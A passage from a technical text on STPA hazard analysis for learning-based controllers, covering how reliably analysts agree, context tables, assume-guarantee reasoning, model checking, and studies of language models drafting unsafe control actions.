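Analyst A has left out the training team and so cannot write a UCA about releasing a policy too early. A's final cause suggests a limit on wind speed, while B's suggests a change to the simulator. Both remedies may be worthwhile, but a company that hired just one of the analysts would probably miss the other's remedy.

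The STPA handbook advises drawing the system boundary around whatever the designers partly control, but two analysts who follow this advice can still disagree about whether to include a simulator that the team bought. A workable rule for tracing causes is to continue until the analyst reaches something that a person on the project could change. By that rule, analyst A stopped too early, because no engineer can directly edit how strongly a policy turns.

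*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) narrows the search for causes with a diagram of the control loop surrounded by prompts, including inaccurate measurements, delayed feedback, disturbances outside the expected range and conflicting commands from another controller. Two analysts who use the diagram will at least look in the same places. One of the prompts for the controller's decision-making is "flaws in creation". For an RL policy, this covers the reward, the simulator, the training scenarios and the network design, so the analyst must still do most of the work of identifying specific causes.

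### Harmless and harmful differences

Two analysts can list different unsafe control actions (UCAs) and still arrive at the same safety constraints. For example, Analyst A might write "the policy steers towards a tree in a crosswind" and Analyst B "the policy does not steer away from a tree in a crosswind". These are different types of UCA, but both lead to the constraint that the drone must keep its distance from trees in a crosswind.

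A difference between the two analysts' lists is harmful if only B writes "the policy descends while a person is standing on the landing spot" and nothing on A's list leads to a constraint about people on the ground. Engineers working from A's list would have no requirement to detect them. Comparing constraints therefore reveals more than comparing UCAs. It also avoids counting a disagreement when A has one entry for "a person or an animal" and B has a separate entry for each.

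An extra entry can also be harmful. If analyst A wrongly concludes that the drone must cut its motors whenever the laser scanner loses its signal, engineers may build that function, and the drone could fall on someone.

Sometimes both analysts consider the same context and reach opposite verdicts. This is usually easier to resolve than an omission, because they can compare their reasons. For example, one may have assumed that the drone can stop within a metre and the other that it needs three, which an engineer can settle by measuring the stopping distance.

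### Scoring two lists

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) uses signal detection theory to measure agreement, treating one analyst's list as a prediction of the other's. Suppose there are 20 possible UCAs for the drone. Analyst A lists eight, analyst B lists ten, and six appear on both lists.

| | B lists it | B does not list it |
|---|---|---|
| A lists it | 6 hits | 2 false alarms |
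| A does not list it | 4 misses | 8 correct rejections |

The names can mislead, because B's list is not necessarily right. A "false alarm" here may be a real danger that B overlooked. With H for hits, M for misses, F for false alarms and C for correct rejections, the two basic scores are:

$$\text{Hit rate} = \frac{H}{H+M} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6 \qquad \text{False alarm rate} = \frac{F}{F+C} = \frac{2}{10} = 0.2$$

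The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for complete opposition:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{HC - FM}{\sqrt{(H+F)(H+M)(C+F)(C+M)}} = \frac{48-8}{\sqrt{8 \times 10 \times 10 \times 12}} \approx 0.41$$

The study describes an MCC of 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong. It describes a hit rate above 0.8 and a false alarm rate below 0.2 as acceptable.

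The MCC depends heavily on the number of correct rejections. If there were 100 possible UCAs instead of 20, the same two lists would have 88 correct rejections and an MCC of 0.64, even though the only added agreement would be on 80 items that neither analyst listed. This is a serious difficulty for STPA, because nobody knows how many UCAs an analyst could have written. A simpler score is the overlap, which divides the number of shared items by the number of items on either list. The overlap here is 6 out of 12, or 50 per cent, regardless of how many UCAs are possible.

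These scores weight every item equally, so they don't show whether Analyst A's four misses were all trivial or included the person on the landing spot.

### What the studies measured

There is little evidence on the reliability and validity of methods that analyse whole systems. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* (Salmon, Read and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as a long-standing problem.

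Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA and two other systems methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics*. They measured whether people got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how well the results matched an external standard. STPA identified the most risks, but its scores on both measures were only weak to moderate. The other two methods scored about the same, with no statistically significant differences.

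A long list of risks is therefore poor evidence that an STPA analysis is stable or accurate. The repeat scores also suggest that differences in skill are only part of the problem, since differences between analysts can't explain why one person gets different results when analysing the same system twice. However, Hulme and colleagues did not compare analysts with one another, so their scores don't measure how much two people using STPA would disagree.

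The 2023 study did compare different analysts, using a related method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). CAST is also based on STAMP and uses a control structure, but it explains an accident that has already happened. Thirty safety and human-factors practitioners analysed the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They had an hour for each of two analyses, four weeks apart.

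The researchers gave participants a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback links, and a list of 17 factors that had contributed to the crash. Participants matched each factor to a link and then classified the factor as a type of control or feedback failure. To measure agreement between people, the researchers made 90 comparisons among the second analyses of ten participants with several years' experience in the field.

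| Measure | Same person, four weeks apart (mean, 30 people) | Different people (median, 10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate for matching factors to links | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Hit rate for classifying factors | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Hit rate for both tasks | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| MCC for both tasks | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The participants did far better than chance, but fell well short of the acceptable level. An analyst who guessed would put a factor on the same link as a colleague did about once in 14 tries. Only 14 of the 90 comparisons had a hit rate above 0.8 for matching factors to links, and only three did for classification.

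Analysts agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with their own earlier judgments. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the ten participants were more experienced than some of the others and had all just completed a second round of training. But if each analyst had a settled opinion that differed from everyone else's, the self-agreement scores in the first column should have been much higher. The disagreement seems to come more from uncertainty about how to apply the method, which better instructions could reduce.

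The task was also much easier than a full STPA. An STPA analyst has to draw the control structure and think of the causes, and according to the study, agreement would have been lower if participants had built their own diagrams. On the other hand, only two of the 30 participants reported medium or high expertise in CAST beforehand. Experts, or teams who discuss their answers, might agree more.

Two other methods in the study did worse, with a median MCC between people of 0.31 for AcciMap and 0.34 for AcciNet. The researchers suggest that CAST's control structure and simple set of failure types may partly explain its advantage. The study also cites an earlier comparison of four independent analyses of South Korea's Sewol ferry disaster. Two analysts' lists of causes overlapped by 65 per cent with CAST and 38 per cent with AcciMap. Overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 per cent, so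 the method affected the results more than the analyst did.

The low classification scores may matter less for an RL agent than they appear to. Suppose a drone flies too close to trees because its reward has no term for separation. One analyst might call this a flawed control algorithm, another a wrong process model, and a third poor feedback to the training team. A policy has no separate algorithm and process model, so the analysts have little basis for choosing between the first two classifications. If all three conclude that the reward must penalise close passes, the disagreement is harmless.

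### An experiment that compared methods

A better-known experiment compared STPA with older methods, rather than comparing analysts with one another. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA on one system, fault tree analysis (FTA) on another, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) on a third. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. FTA works backwards from an accident to combinations of events that could cause it, while FMEA works forwards from the failure of each component.

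| Average over the three systems | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall": share of all the safety requirements found | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA scored highest on both measures of effectiveness, and the differences in recall were statistically significant, but each method had only three results. The recall figures add up to exactly 1, which suggests either that no two groups found the same requirement or that the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. In either case, STPA's recall of 0.443 is its share of the combined total. The proportion it found of the requirements the systems needed can't be calculated, because nobody knew the full set.

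The experiment can't show whether analysts agree, because no two groups used STPA on the same system. Within each group, the students compared their individual requirements and merged them into a common list, and the published scores come from the merged lists. The individual lists would have shown how much the requirements differed among seven people with the same training and documents.

### A context table for train doors

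One way to reduce disagreement is to make every analyst consider the same contexts. Thomas's definition treats the context as a separate part of each UCA, so an analyst can build contexts systematically by listing the variables that could make a command unsafe, giving each a few possible values, and writing a row for every combination. The *STPA Primer*'s chapter on formal tools includes a systematic method for generating UCAs.

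Thomas and Leveson used a train-door controller as an example in 2011, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner gave their students a similar one. The controller receives information about the train, the doors and any emergency, and can command the doors to open or close. The table below covers the Open command with three variables of two values each, which gives 2³ = 8 contexts. The verdicts are ones an analyst might give.

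| Train | Location | Emergency | Hazard if Open is given? | Hazard if Open is not given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | At a platform | No | No | No |
| Stopped | At a platform | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stopped | Away from a platform | No | Yes | No |
| Stopped | Away from a platform | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moving | At a platform | No | Yes | No |
| Moving | At a platform | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving | Away from a platform | No | Yes | No |
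| Moving | Away from a platform | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nine of the 16 verdicts are "Yes". Many of these differ only in a variable that does not affect the answer, so the analyst can combine them into three UCAs:

- The controller gives Open while the train is moving.
- The controller gives Open while the train is stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency.
- The controller does not give Open during an emergency.

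The table also exposes a conflict. In an emergency on a moving train, passengers may be trapped if the doors stay closed and may fall out if they open. Let P(c) mean that giving the command in context c is hazardous, and N(c) that not giving it is hazardous. The door controller can be safe in every context only if:

$$\text{there is no context } c \text{ for which both } P(c) \text{ and } N(c) \text{ are true}$$

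Two rows break this condition, and changing the door controller alone cannot fix them. The designers might decide that passengers should move to another carriage while the train stops, and that the doors can open once it has stopped. A second analyst who already had this plan in mind would answer "No" in the last column of both rows. The two analysts would then agree on 14 of the 16 verdicts and know which two to discuss.

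The table also solves the scoring problem, because the number of possible answers is fixed. Treating the first analyst's answers as a prediction of the second's gives 7 hits, 2 false alarms, no misses and 7 correct rejections, for an MCC of 0.78.

A table that covers every combination of its variables can still be missing a variable. In the first row, the train is stopped at a platform with no emergency, and not opening the doors seems harmless unless they are closing on a passenger, in which case the controller has to reopen them. Adding a variable for whether someone is caught in the doorway doubles the table to 16 rows and reveals this hazard. Two analysts who both forgot the variable could have agreed on every verdict and still missed the hazard.

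### Ten variables in five bands

An RL agent usually needs far more contexts. The drone's situation might include its forward distance and sideways offset from a tree, its height, its speed in three directions, two angles of tilt, and the speed and direction of the wind. These are ten continuous variables, so the analyst first has to divide each into bands. With five bands for each variable, the number of contexts for a single action is:

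$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

An analyst who spent one minute on each context and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 81 years. The drone's policy also has many possible actions, each with its own table. Dividing each of the braking agent's 15 inputs into five bands gives more than 30 billion contexts. Software can list the rows, but somebody still has to provide or check the rule that determines each verdict.

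The analyst could consider only three variables at a time. There are 120 ways to choose three variables from ten, and each choice has 5³ = 125 combinations of values, so the total falls to 15,000 contexts, or about 250 hours' work. But the analyst must then assume something about the other seven variables. An analyst who assumes the worst may mark almost every row hazardous, far more than one who assumes normal conditions. The table would also miss hazards that depend on four or more variables.

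The bands themselves are another judgement. In the earlier Have Leash illustration, the wingman must stay 150 metres from the lead aircraft and can slow by 2 metres per second every second. If it is closing at speed v, it has to start slowing at a distance of at least:

$$d = 150 + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 2}$$

Continuing to close becomes hazardous at 175 metres when the closing speed is 10 metres per second, at 250 metres when it is 20 and at 375 metres when it is 30. Suppose an analyst uses a band from 150 to 250 metres. At 20 metres per second, continuing to close is hazardous anywhere in the band. At 10 metres per second, it is hazardous at 160 metres but still safe at 240, so answering "Yes" for the whole band would forbid safe flying and answering "No" would permit a breach of the minimum separation. Another analyst might put the edge at 175 metres, which would solve the problem at 10 metres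 per second but create it at other speeds. Narrower bands reduce the error, but ten bands for each of the ten variables would give 10 billion contexts.

For this hazard, the analyst can use the formula as the context: "the policy does not slow down when the distance is less than 150 + v²/4". This replaces a large block of the table with a single rule, which a second analyst can check and an engineer can search for in a flight log. It works because the physics of stopping is well understood, but there is no similar formula for how a pilot will react to being overruled by a copilot.

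A context table defines only which actions would be unsafe. Engineers can compare a conventional door controller's rule with every row of the table. But an RL policy may respond correctly at one point in a row's band of values and incorrectly at another, so one successful test doesn't show that it is safe throughout that row.

### Writing down functions and assumptions

Alves and colleagues recommended another remedy, which is to write down each component's functions and its assumptions about the others. An engineer can then use assume-guarantee reasoning, which checks whether each component's guarantees meet the assumptions of the components that depend on it. This example covers the landing gear on an aircraft with an autonomous copilot, and its figures are invented.

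| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed sensor | A heater keeps it free of ice | The reading is within 3 knots of the true airspeed |
| Copilot | The reading is exact | It gives Lower only at a reading of 250 knots or less |
| Landing gear | The true airspeed is no more than 250 knots | The gear is down and locked within 15 seconds |

The copilot assumes a more accurate airspeed reading than the sensor guarantees. At a reading of 250 knots, the true airspeed could be 253, which is too fast for the gear, so the copilot should wait for a reading of 247 knots or less. The sensor also needs a working heater, but no component in the table guarantees one. Neither finding takes unusual insight, so two analysts with the same table should reach both.

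The same practice might have saved the Mars Polar Lander. If engineers had written down the assumption that a signal from the leg sensors meant the lander had touched down, they could have compared it with what the sensors did when the legs unfolded. They would have needed to know about the false signals, since the method can only check what somebody has recorded.

For a trained policy, engineers can fill in part of the "assumes" column from the training set-up. The braking agent's entry should include the range of pedestrian speeds in its simulator, so analysts would easily spot that an ordinary walking pace was missing. But the policy may also depend on some regularity in the simulator that nobody noticed and therefore nobody documented.

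The "guarantees" column is harder to fill in because nobody specified what the policy would do. Engineers can replace the guarantee with a test result, such as "keeps its distance in at least 95 per cent of flights in these conditions". This is much weaker than a rule that always holds, because the policy might fail every time in one situation, such as an approach with a tailwind. Failure rates can also add up across components. If a sensor meets its guarantee on 99 per cent of flights and the policy on 95 per cent, the system could fail on as many as 6 per cent.

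Designers can avoid relying on a guarantee from the policy by placing a run-time assurance filter after it. The policy's entry then becomes "may give any command", as in the black-box analysis of the XQ-58A, and the filter's entry contains the guarantee. Engineers can check the filter's rules because they wrote them, but the guarantee covers only the hazards those rules address. Ganeriwala and colleagues could check their learning copilot with assumptions and guarantees partly because it ran on explicit rules instead of a neural network.

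### What judgement adds

These remedies work best on hazards that somebody already has in mind. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that writing loss scenarios "ultimately relies on creative thinking" and on familiarity with how the components interact. Somebody had to imagine the Have Leash scenario in which a crew member turns the filter back on when the aircraft is already breaking a limit, because a context table with distance, speed and position would have no row for it.

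This is a good reason not to reduce STPA to a checklist. Analysts who all followed the same incomplete checklist would agree perfectly and miss the same hazards. But the argument justifies differences only in what analysts think of, not in how they judge the same facts. If two analysts disagree about whether the doors may open on a moving train, they need to compare their assumptions rather than use a more creative method.

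When analysts miss different hazards, combining their lists can catch more of them. If three analysts each have an independent 60 per cent chance of finding a particular hazard, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will find it (1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94). *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* found some support for this with Net-HARMS. Individual participants performed poorly against an expert analysis, but their combined results were significantly better. The benefit shrinks if the analysts work from the same control structure diagram, because anything missing from the diagram is likely to be missing from all their lists.

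*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that combining unreliable analyses also adds false alarms. For an aircraft, this is usually acceptable, since a false alarm takes some of the engineers' time and a missed hazard may kill people. A simulator can also settle some of the disputes. If one analyst thinks that a weak turn in a light crosswind will take the drone too close to a tree and the other doesn't, an engineer can make the simulated drone perform that turn. Just running the policy wouldn't settle the dispute, because the policy might never make that turn in a hundred flights, even if the turn is unsafe.

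Combining methods may also help. Researchers at the University of Queensland held three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from industry, to compare STPA with three other methods on automation projects. They concluded that no method was effective alone across all the cases.

Two analysts should first work separately, including on the control structure, so that one person's omissions don't limit the other. They can then merge their diagrams, convert their findings into constraints, and fill in a shared context table for the most serious hazards. If they keep their original lists, they can also calculate the overlap, which few published STPA analyses report. Low overlap would be a reason to bring in a third analyst before anyone flies the drone.

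## Automating parts of the analysis

Having a second analyst repeat an STPA doubles an already heavy workload. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with five components and 20 commands can require 80 unsafe control actions (UCAs) and 320 loss scenarios, at four UCAs per command and four scenarios per UCA. Alves and colleagues wanted to automate most of the analysis, including the search for causes and inconsistencies, because of workloads like this.

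Software can track the links between findings, list every context, check a formal model for paths to a hazard, or write UCAs and scenarios in prose. Only the last task requires a language model. The others follow fixed rules, so their results depend on what people enter.

### Keeping track of the links

For the landing-gear study, Alves and colleagues used SAHRA, a tool from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences that adds STPA to a commercial program for drawing system designs. They chose it mainly because it let engineers keep the hazard analysis and the design diagrams in one place. Raeisdanaei and colleagues instead store each loss, hazard and UCA as a Python object with explicit links to the others.

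These links are most useful when something changes. If a drone team raises the minimum separation from 0.25 to 0.5 metres, a program can use them to list every UCA, scenario and requirement that depends on the old figure. A program could also have prevented the copying error in the Have Leash requirements by filling in each name from the control structure.

A program can easily check that a UCA is linked to a hazard, but not that the link makes sense. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o for UCAs for an airliner's wheel brakes. One was that the brake unit "does not engage Autobrake mode when required", which the model linked to the hazard of aircraft flying too close together. The format is correct, but wheel brakes do not keep aircraft apart in flight, and "when required" does not specify a context.

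The researchers also had a language model judge whether 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the STPA handbook belonged together. It found every link in the handbook and proposed nine more. Some of these were probably omissions in the handbook, such as the link between exposing a bystander to radiation and injuring one. But the scores for one of the five systems imply that the model linked all 21 pairs, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done equally well on that system. The method is therefore good for finding missing links, but it is poor at rejecting wrong ones.

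### From a control structure to a path to a hazard

A model checker is a program that examines every sequence of events a formal model allows. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, use one to check software against the results of an STPA. They demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control in a Lego robot, but the garage door from the first section is simpler:

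1. The analyst draws the control structure and lists the variables that affect whether a command is safe. For the command Close, these include whether a car is in the doorway and whether the light beam is broken.
2. The analyst marks the contexts in which the command is unsafe, and software translates them into formulas.
3. An engineer describes the controller's behaviour as a statechart, a diagram of its possible states and the conditions for moving between them.
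4. Software converts the statechart into the input language of a model checker, which looks for a sequence that breaks a formula. If there is one, the checker returns it step by step.
5. Software generates test cases for the real program and records which safety requirement each one tests.

The UCA "the opener gives Close while a car stands in the doorway" becomes:

$$G(\text{car in doorway} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{Close})$$

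G means "at every step", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". Suppose the opener's rule is to give Close whenever the user presses the button and the beam is unbroken. The checker could return this path:

| Step | Car in doorway | Beam | Button | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Unbroken | Not pressed | None |
| 2 | Yes | Broken by the front wheels | Not pressed | None |
| 3 | Yes | Unbroken, with wheels on either side | Not pressed | None |
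| 4 | Yes | Unbroken | Pressed | Close |

The path gives most of a loss scenario, and the checker finds it even if no one has imagined a car stopping with its wheels on either side of the beam. But it can do this only if the engineer has modelled the car and the beam as separate variables. If the engineer assumes that a car in the doorway always breaks the beam, the checker will report that the design is safe.

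Engineers can also introduce errors when they write the checker's input. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) describes earlier work in which they built this input by hand from the software's specification. Automatic conversion from a statechart avoids copying errors, but any mistake in the statechart will also appear in the input.

### Choosing what a formula means

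The English wording of a UCA can be ambiguous, so translating it into a formula can require a judgement. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, point out that "not given" has two reasonable meanings. Avoiding this UCA could require the controller to give the command at every step while the context lasts, or only once during that time. They prefer the second meaning because the first also covers commands that come too late or stop too soon.

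In this example, the garage door presses on an obstruction for four steps. The table shows how different responses are judged under their rules and under the stricter meaning of "not given".

| Steps with the command Reverse | Given at every step | Given at least once | Not too late | Not stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1 only | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
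| 3 and 4 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The response in the second row is safe if a single Reverse signal makes the motor run until the door is fully open, but dangerous if the motor runs only while it receives the signal. An engineer therefore has to know how the motor works to choose the right formula. The rule for "too late" also requires a response in the first step, so an analyst who wants to allow half a second has to include that delay in the context.

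Petzold and von Hanxleden then generate a controller's statechart from the formulas, so engineers don't have to write it by hand. This works only if the UCAs do not contradict one another, so a conflict like the one over opening train doors in an emergency must be resolved first. They also add "desired control actions" to STPA, because an opener that never closes the door would satisfy the formula about the car.

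### What a neural policy does to the model

Engineers cannot draw a statechart of an RL policy from its design, because nobody specified its states or the conditions for moving between them. Combining STPA with a model checker is rare for learning systems in general, and only one of the 31 papers in the survey by Qi and colleagues did so.

One solution is to let the policy give any command at any step, as Bowers and Thomas did informally for the XQ-58A. Without safeguards, the checker immediately returns a path in which the opener gives Close with a car in the doorway. The engineer can then add a safeguard, such as a pressure mat that stops the motor when it senses weight, and ask the checker for a path that defeats it, such as one in which a car's wheels are on either side of the mat. This approach suits run-time assurance because engineers can model its rules exactly.

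Engineers could also approximate the policy with a table of the commands it gives in each band of distance, speed and so on. A proof about the table applies to the policy only if the table includes every command the policy can give in each band. A few test runs per band cannot show that it does. Engineers would also need to make a new table whenever they retrained the policy.

The formulas are still useful without a model of the policy, because a program can check them against recorded flights if engineers have defined commands such as "avoid the tree" in terms of measurable movement. This check doesn't prove that the formulas hold for every flight, since it covers only flights that took place. But two engineers who apply the same formula to the same log will get the same answer, whereas they might disagree if each judged by eye whether the drone turned "in time".

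### ChatGPT as an analyst in 2023

Language models can produce the parts of an analysis that fixed rules cannot. In an early experiment, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to find UCAs for a car's automatic emergency brake and for a system that adjusts customers' electricity use to supply. It compared the results with published analyses by experts.

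| How the team used ChatGPT | Comparison with the experts' UCAs |
|---|---|
| One request for the whole analysis | Missed some and added others |
| A request for each step, without reviewing the answers | Found all of them and added others |
| A request for each step, with experts reviewing each answer before the next | Found all of them and added the most |

The last method took the most time and skill. Its results were partly the experts' own work, so they do not show what ChatGPT could do alone. The reference analyses were also a low standard for comparison. For the brake command, the experts listed only four UCAs, one of which was little more than a statement that failing to brake causes a hazard.

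The wording of the prompt affected the results. For 38 commands in the electricity system, a prompt that spelled out the parts of a UCA raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points compared with a plain request. But it produced an average of 1.5 fewer correct UCAs per command than a general-purpose prompt. An analyst can discard a wrong UCA but may never notice a missing one, so the prompt with the higher share of correct answers is not necessarily safer.

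### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies of language models working alone found serious weaknesses. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to perform STPA. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive, but neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier answers, a basic failure in a method where each step builds on the last. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested an older hazard analysis method and found that only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. The proposed safeguards were mostly procedures for people to follow.

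Raeisdanaei and colleagues had much better results with GPT-4o, after giving it an image of the control structure, the losses and hazards, and some examples. People familiar with STPA rated 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios:

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCAs | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

Two earlier studies they cite found that about half of the output, or less, was correct. The 98 per cent score for loss scenarios is misleading, however. Twenty-two of the scenarios concerned hazards from other systems, including "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", and the raters accepted all 22 as correct and useful in an analysis of wheel brakes. If the raters had rejected them, the score would have been 27 out of 50. The researchers had included those hazards in the prompt, so the model was partly following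 its instructions. Other scenarios gave only a broken part, such as a failed wing, as the cause, which engineers can generally identify without STPA.

The 78 per cent score for UCAs is more convincing, though the example comes from a public handbook that may have been in the model's training data. The study also did not measure how many of the handbook's own UCAs the model recovered, so a model could score 100 per cent by listing a few obvious ones and missing many others.

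Long lists of generated hazards can also be repetitive. For the trail-recommendation chatbot mentioned earlier, Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 1,159 hazards from 145 losses for less than $2. With human supervision, the model then merged them into 50 distinct entries. Some of these are not hazards by the handbook's criteria. For example, the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring the system's performance is a missing safeguard. Hong and colleagues still found useful surprises, such as the chatbot sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas, and they leave it to developers to judge which findings matter.

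### A complete table of an incomplete diagram

The newest of these experiments, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), tries to prevent omissions by limiting what the language model decides. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates an entry for each combination of command and UCA type, and the model must either fill in the entry or explain why that type does not apply.

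The team tested five models on a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 UCA entries per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Another test, in which four models analysed the same description of the tool itself, shows the reason for this gap most clearly. In the table below, the number of commands is the number of entries divided by four. The last column uses the number of safety constraints because the tool creates one for each entry that applies.

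| Model | UCA entries | Commands in the model's diagram | Entries that led to a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 12 | 38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 12 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 32 | 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 62 | 241 |

The code creates four entries for each command, so the tables differ in length only because the control structures differ. GPT-4o's table was complete for 12 commands and covered no others. Some of Claude's 62 commands may be trivial or duplicates, and Tetteh and colleagues had no expert analysis to check them against. But the result shows that a table with no gaps is poor evidence of a thorough analysis when the same model also drew the control structure diagram.

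The tool also rejects constraints with vague terms such as "adequate" or "timely", and it won't produce a PDF report until the errors are fixed or an engineer gives a written reason to override them. This makes constraints easier to test, but a model can satisfy the check by inventing a number. For example, "The controller shall brake within 200 milliseconds" passes even if the car needs to brake within 100 milliseconds.

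### Repeatable output and correct output

Tetteh and colleagues repeated their tests with different random seeds. On the three conventional systems, the number of entries usually varied by 12 per cent or less. In the analysis of the tool itself, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced exactly 128 entries every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 253 and varied by about 17. These figures are not directly comparable with the much larger variation among human analysts in the previous section, because they measure different things. A constant number of entries mainly shows that the model drew a diagram with the same number of commands each time. It doesn't show that the UCAs were the same or correct.

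A model can give consistent results across runs and still omit the person on the drone's landing spot every time. More runs won't help if the omission comes from the model's training or from the description in the prompt. Different models may omit different things, so a second model is probably a better check than a second run.

Most of the apparent disagreement between two models' lists can come from the choice of program that matches their findings. An early version of the tool matched findings by their labels and reported total disagreement when models used different names for the same controller. The current version matches two findings if they share more than 40 per cent of their main words. This rule matches "the controller gives Open while the train is moving" with "the controller does not give Open while the train is moving", because they share four of their eight main words. A program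 that compares meanings raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points for losses, hazards, UCAs and constraints.

### Where the judgement goes

Automation removes some personal judgement, since code that lists four types of UCA for every command will not skip any. But much of the judgement moves to whoever chooses the model and writes the prompt. When Tetteh and colleagues added a long set of rules to the prompt, the average number of entries fell from 143 to 97. When they varied the system description without adding or removing components, a 66-word version produced 60 entries, a 227-word version 48 and a 490-word version 80. Two engineers who describe the same drone in different words could therefore get substantially different analyses.

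The rules did improve the answers in other ways. The team wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as inventing safety standards, and scored the responses from 0 to 2. The average rose from 1.03 to 1.85 with rules specific to hazard analysis, but only to 1.05 with general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. The team also wrote the scoring guide, so these figures depend partly on its own idea of a good answer.

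The choice of reference analysis also involves judgement. It is much easier for a model to find every UCA on a list of four vague ones than on a list of a hundred specific ones. If the experts missed a hazard, a model that finds it may even be penalised for a false alarm.

A fairer test, as with DeepSTPA, would be to give a language model the drone's control structure and training set-up, withhold the test results, and count how many of the known failures it predicts. The experiments on brakes, pumps and landing systems used conventional designs, so they provide little evidence about RL controllers. The five models in the July 2026 comparison were well behind the best available by then, and newer ones may do much better.

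### What to hand over

The evidence supports using software to maintain links, create entries for every command and check formulas against models or flight logs. It also supports using language models to suggest additional UCAs and scenarios, as long as someone reviews them. At two minutes each, reviewing 183 entries takes about six hours, which is reasonable for an aircraft. Analysts should write their own lists before they see the model's, just as two human analysts should before they see each other's. Recording the source of each finding would then show how many of the analysts' UCAs the model also found and how many of its own passed review.

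Reviewers should start with the entries that the model marked "not applicable", because a real UCA that the model dismissed disappears from the analysis, while a false one takes only a few minutes to reject. GPT-4o mini dismissed 23 of its 48 entries in the test above. In another test, eight of DeepSeek-V3's answers were cut short, and the tool recorded them as not applicable. The log records the truncation, but "not analysed" would be a safer label.

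Simulation can automate some of the review. If a language model generates a scenario in which the drone turns back before it has passed a tree, engineers can run that situation many times and see whether the drone does turn back. They can't test a scenario with a person on the landing spot if the simulator has no people in it, so someone has to notice that the test is impossible and find another way to check the scenario.

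Modeling the control structure is the step that most needs a person who knows the system. When Tetteh and colleagues left the voting component out of the short description of their tool, the analysis contained no hazards about voting. Similarly, a language model given a description of an aircraft's smoke valves is unlikely to discover that a battery malfunction can disable them unless the description includes the wiring. For an RL controller, the description should also cover the reward, the limits of the simulator and the conditions in which the policy has already failed.

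## Judging the analysis sufficient and revising it after retraining

Someone outside the project, such as a certification engineer or the officer who authorises a test flight, has to accept or reject the analysis. STPA can't prove to that reviewer that the analysts found every unsafe control action (UCA) and every cause, because people draw the control structure and choose the contexts, and no calculation will reveal a connection or context they left out.

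Analysts can prove something narrower. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts loss scenarios into four classes, which amount to the possible answers to three yes-or-no questions. Did the controller act unsafely? If it did, was its information correct? If it did not, did the right command reach the process? For the UCA "the policy does not steer away while a tree is close ahead", the classes look like this:

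| Class | Invented scenario for the delivery drone |
|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The laser scanner correctly shows the tree, and the policy holds its course |
| Unsafe feedback | Low sun blinds the scanner, so its signal shows no tree |
| Unsafe control path | The policy steers away, but a loose connector cuts its commands off from the motors |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The motors receive the commands, but ice on the rotors keeps the drone from turning |

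The questions allow only four classes. Combining these with the four types of UCA gives 16 templates for each command, so a reviewer can quickly spot an empty one. But each class can have any number of causes, and the templates give no way to tell whether the analyst has found them all. Thomas lists 14 projects that used the classes and reports that every one found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. This supports using the classes, but it also warns that an analysis can look finished and still have many gaps.

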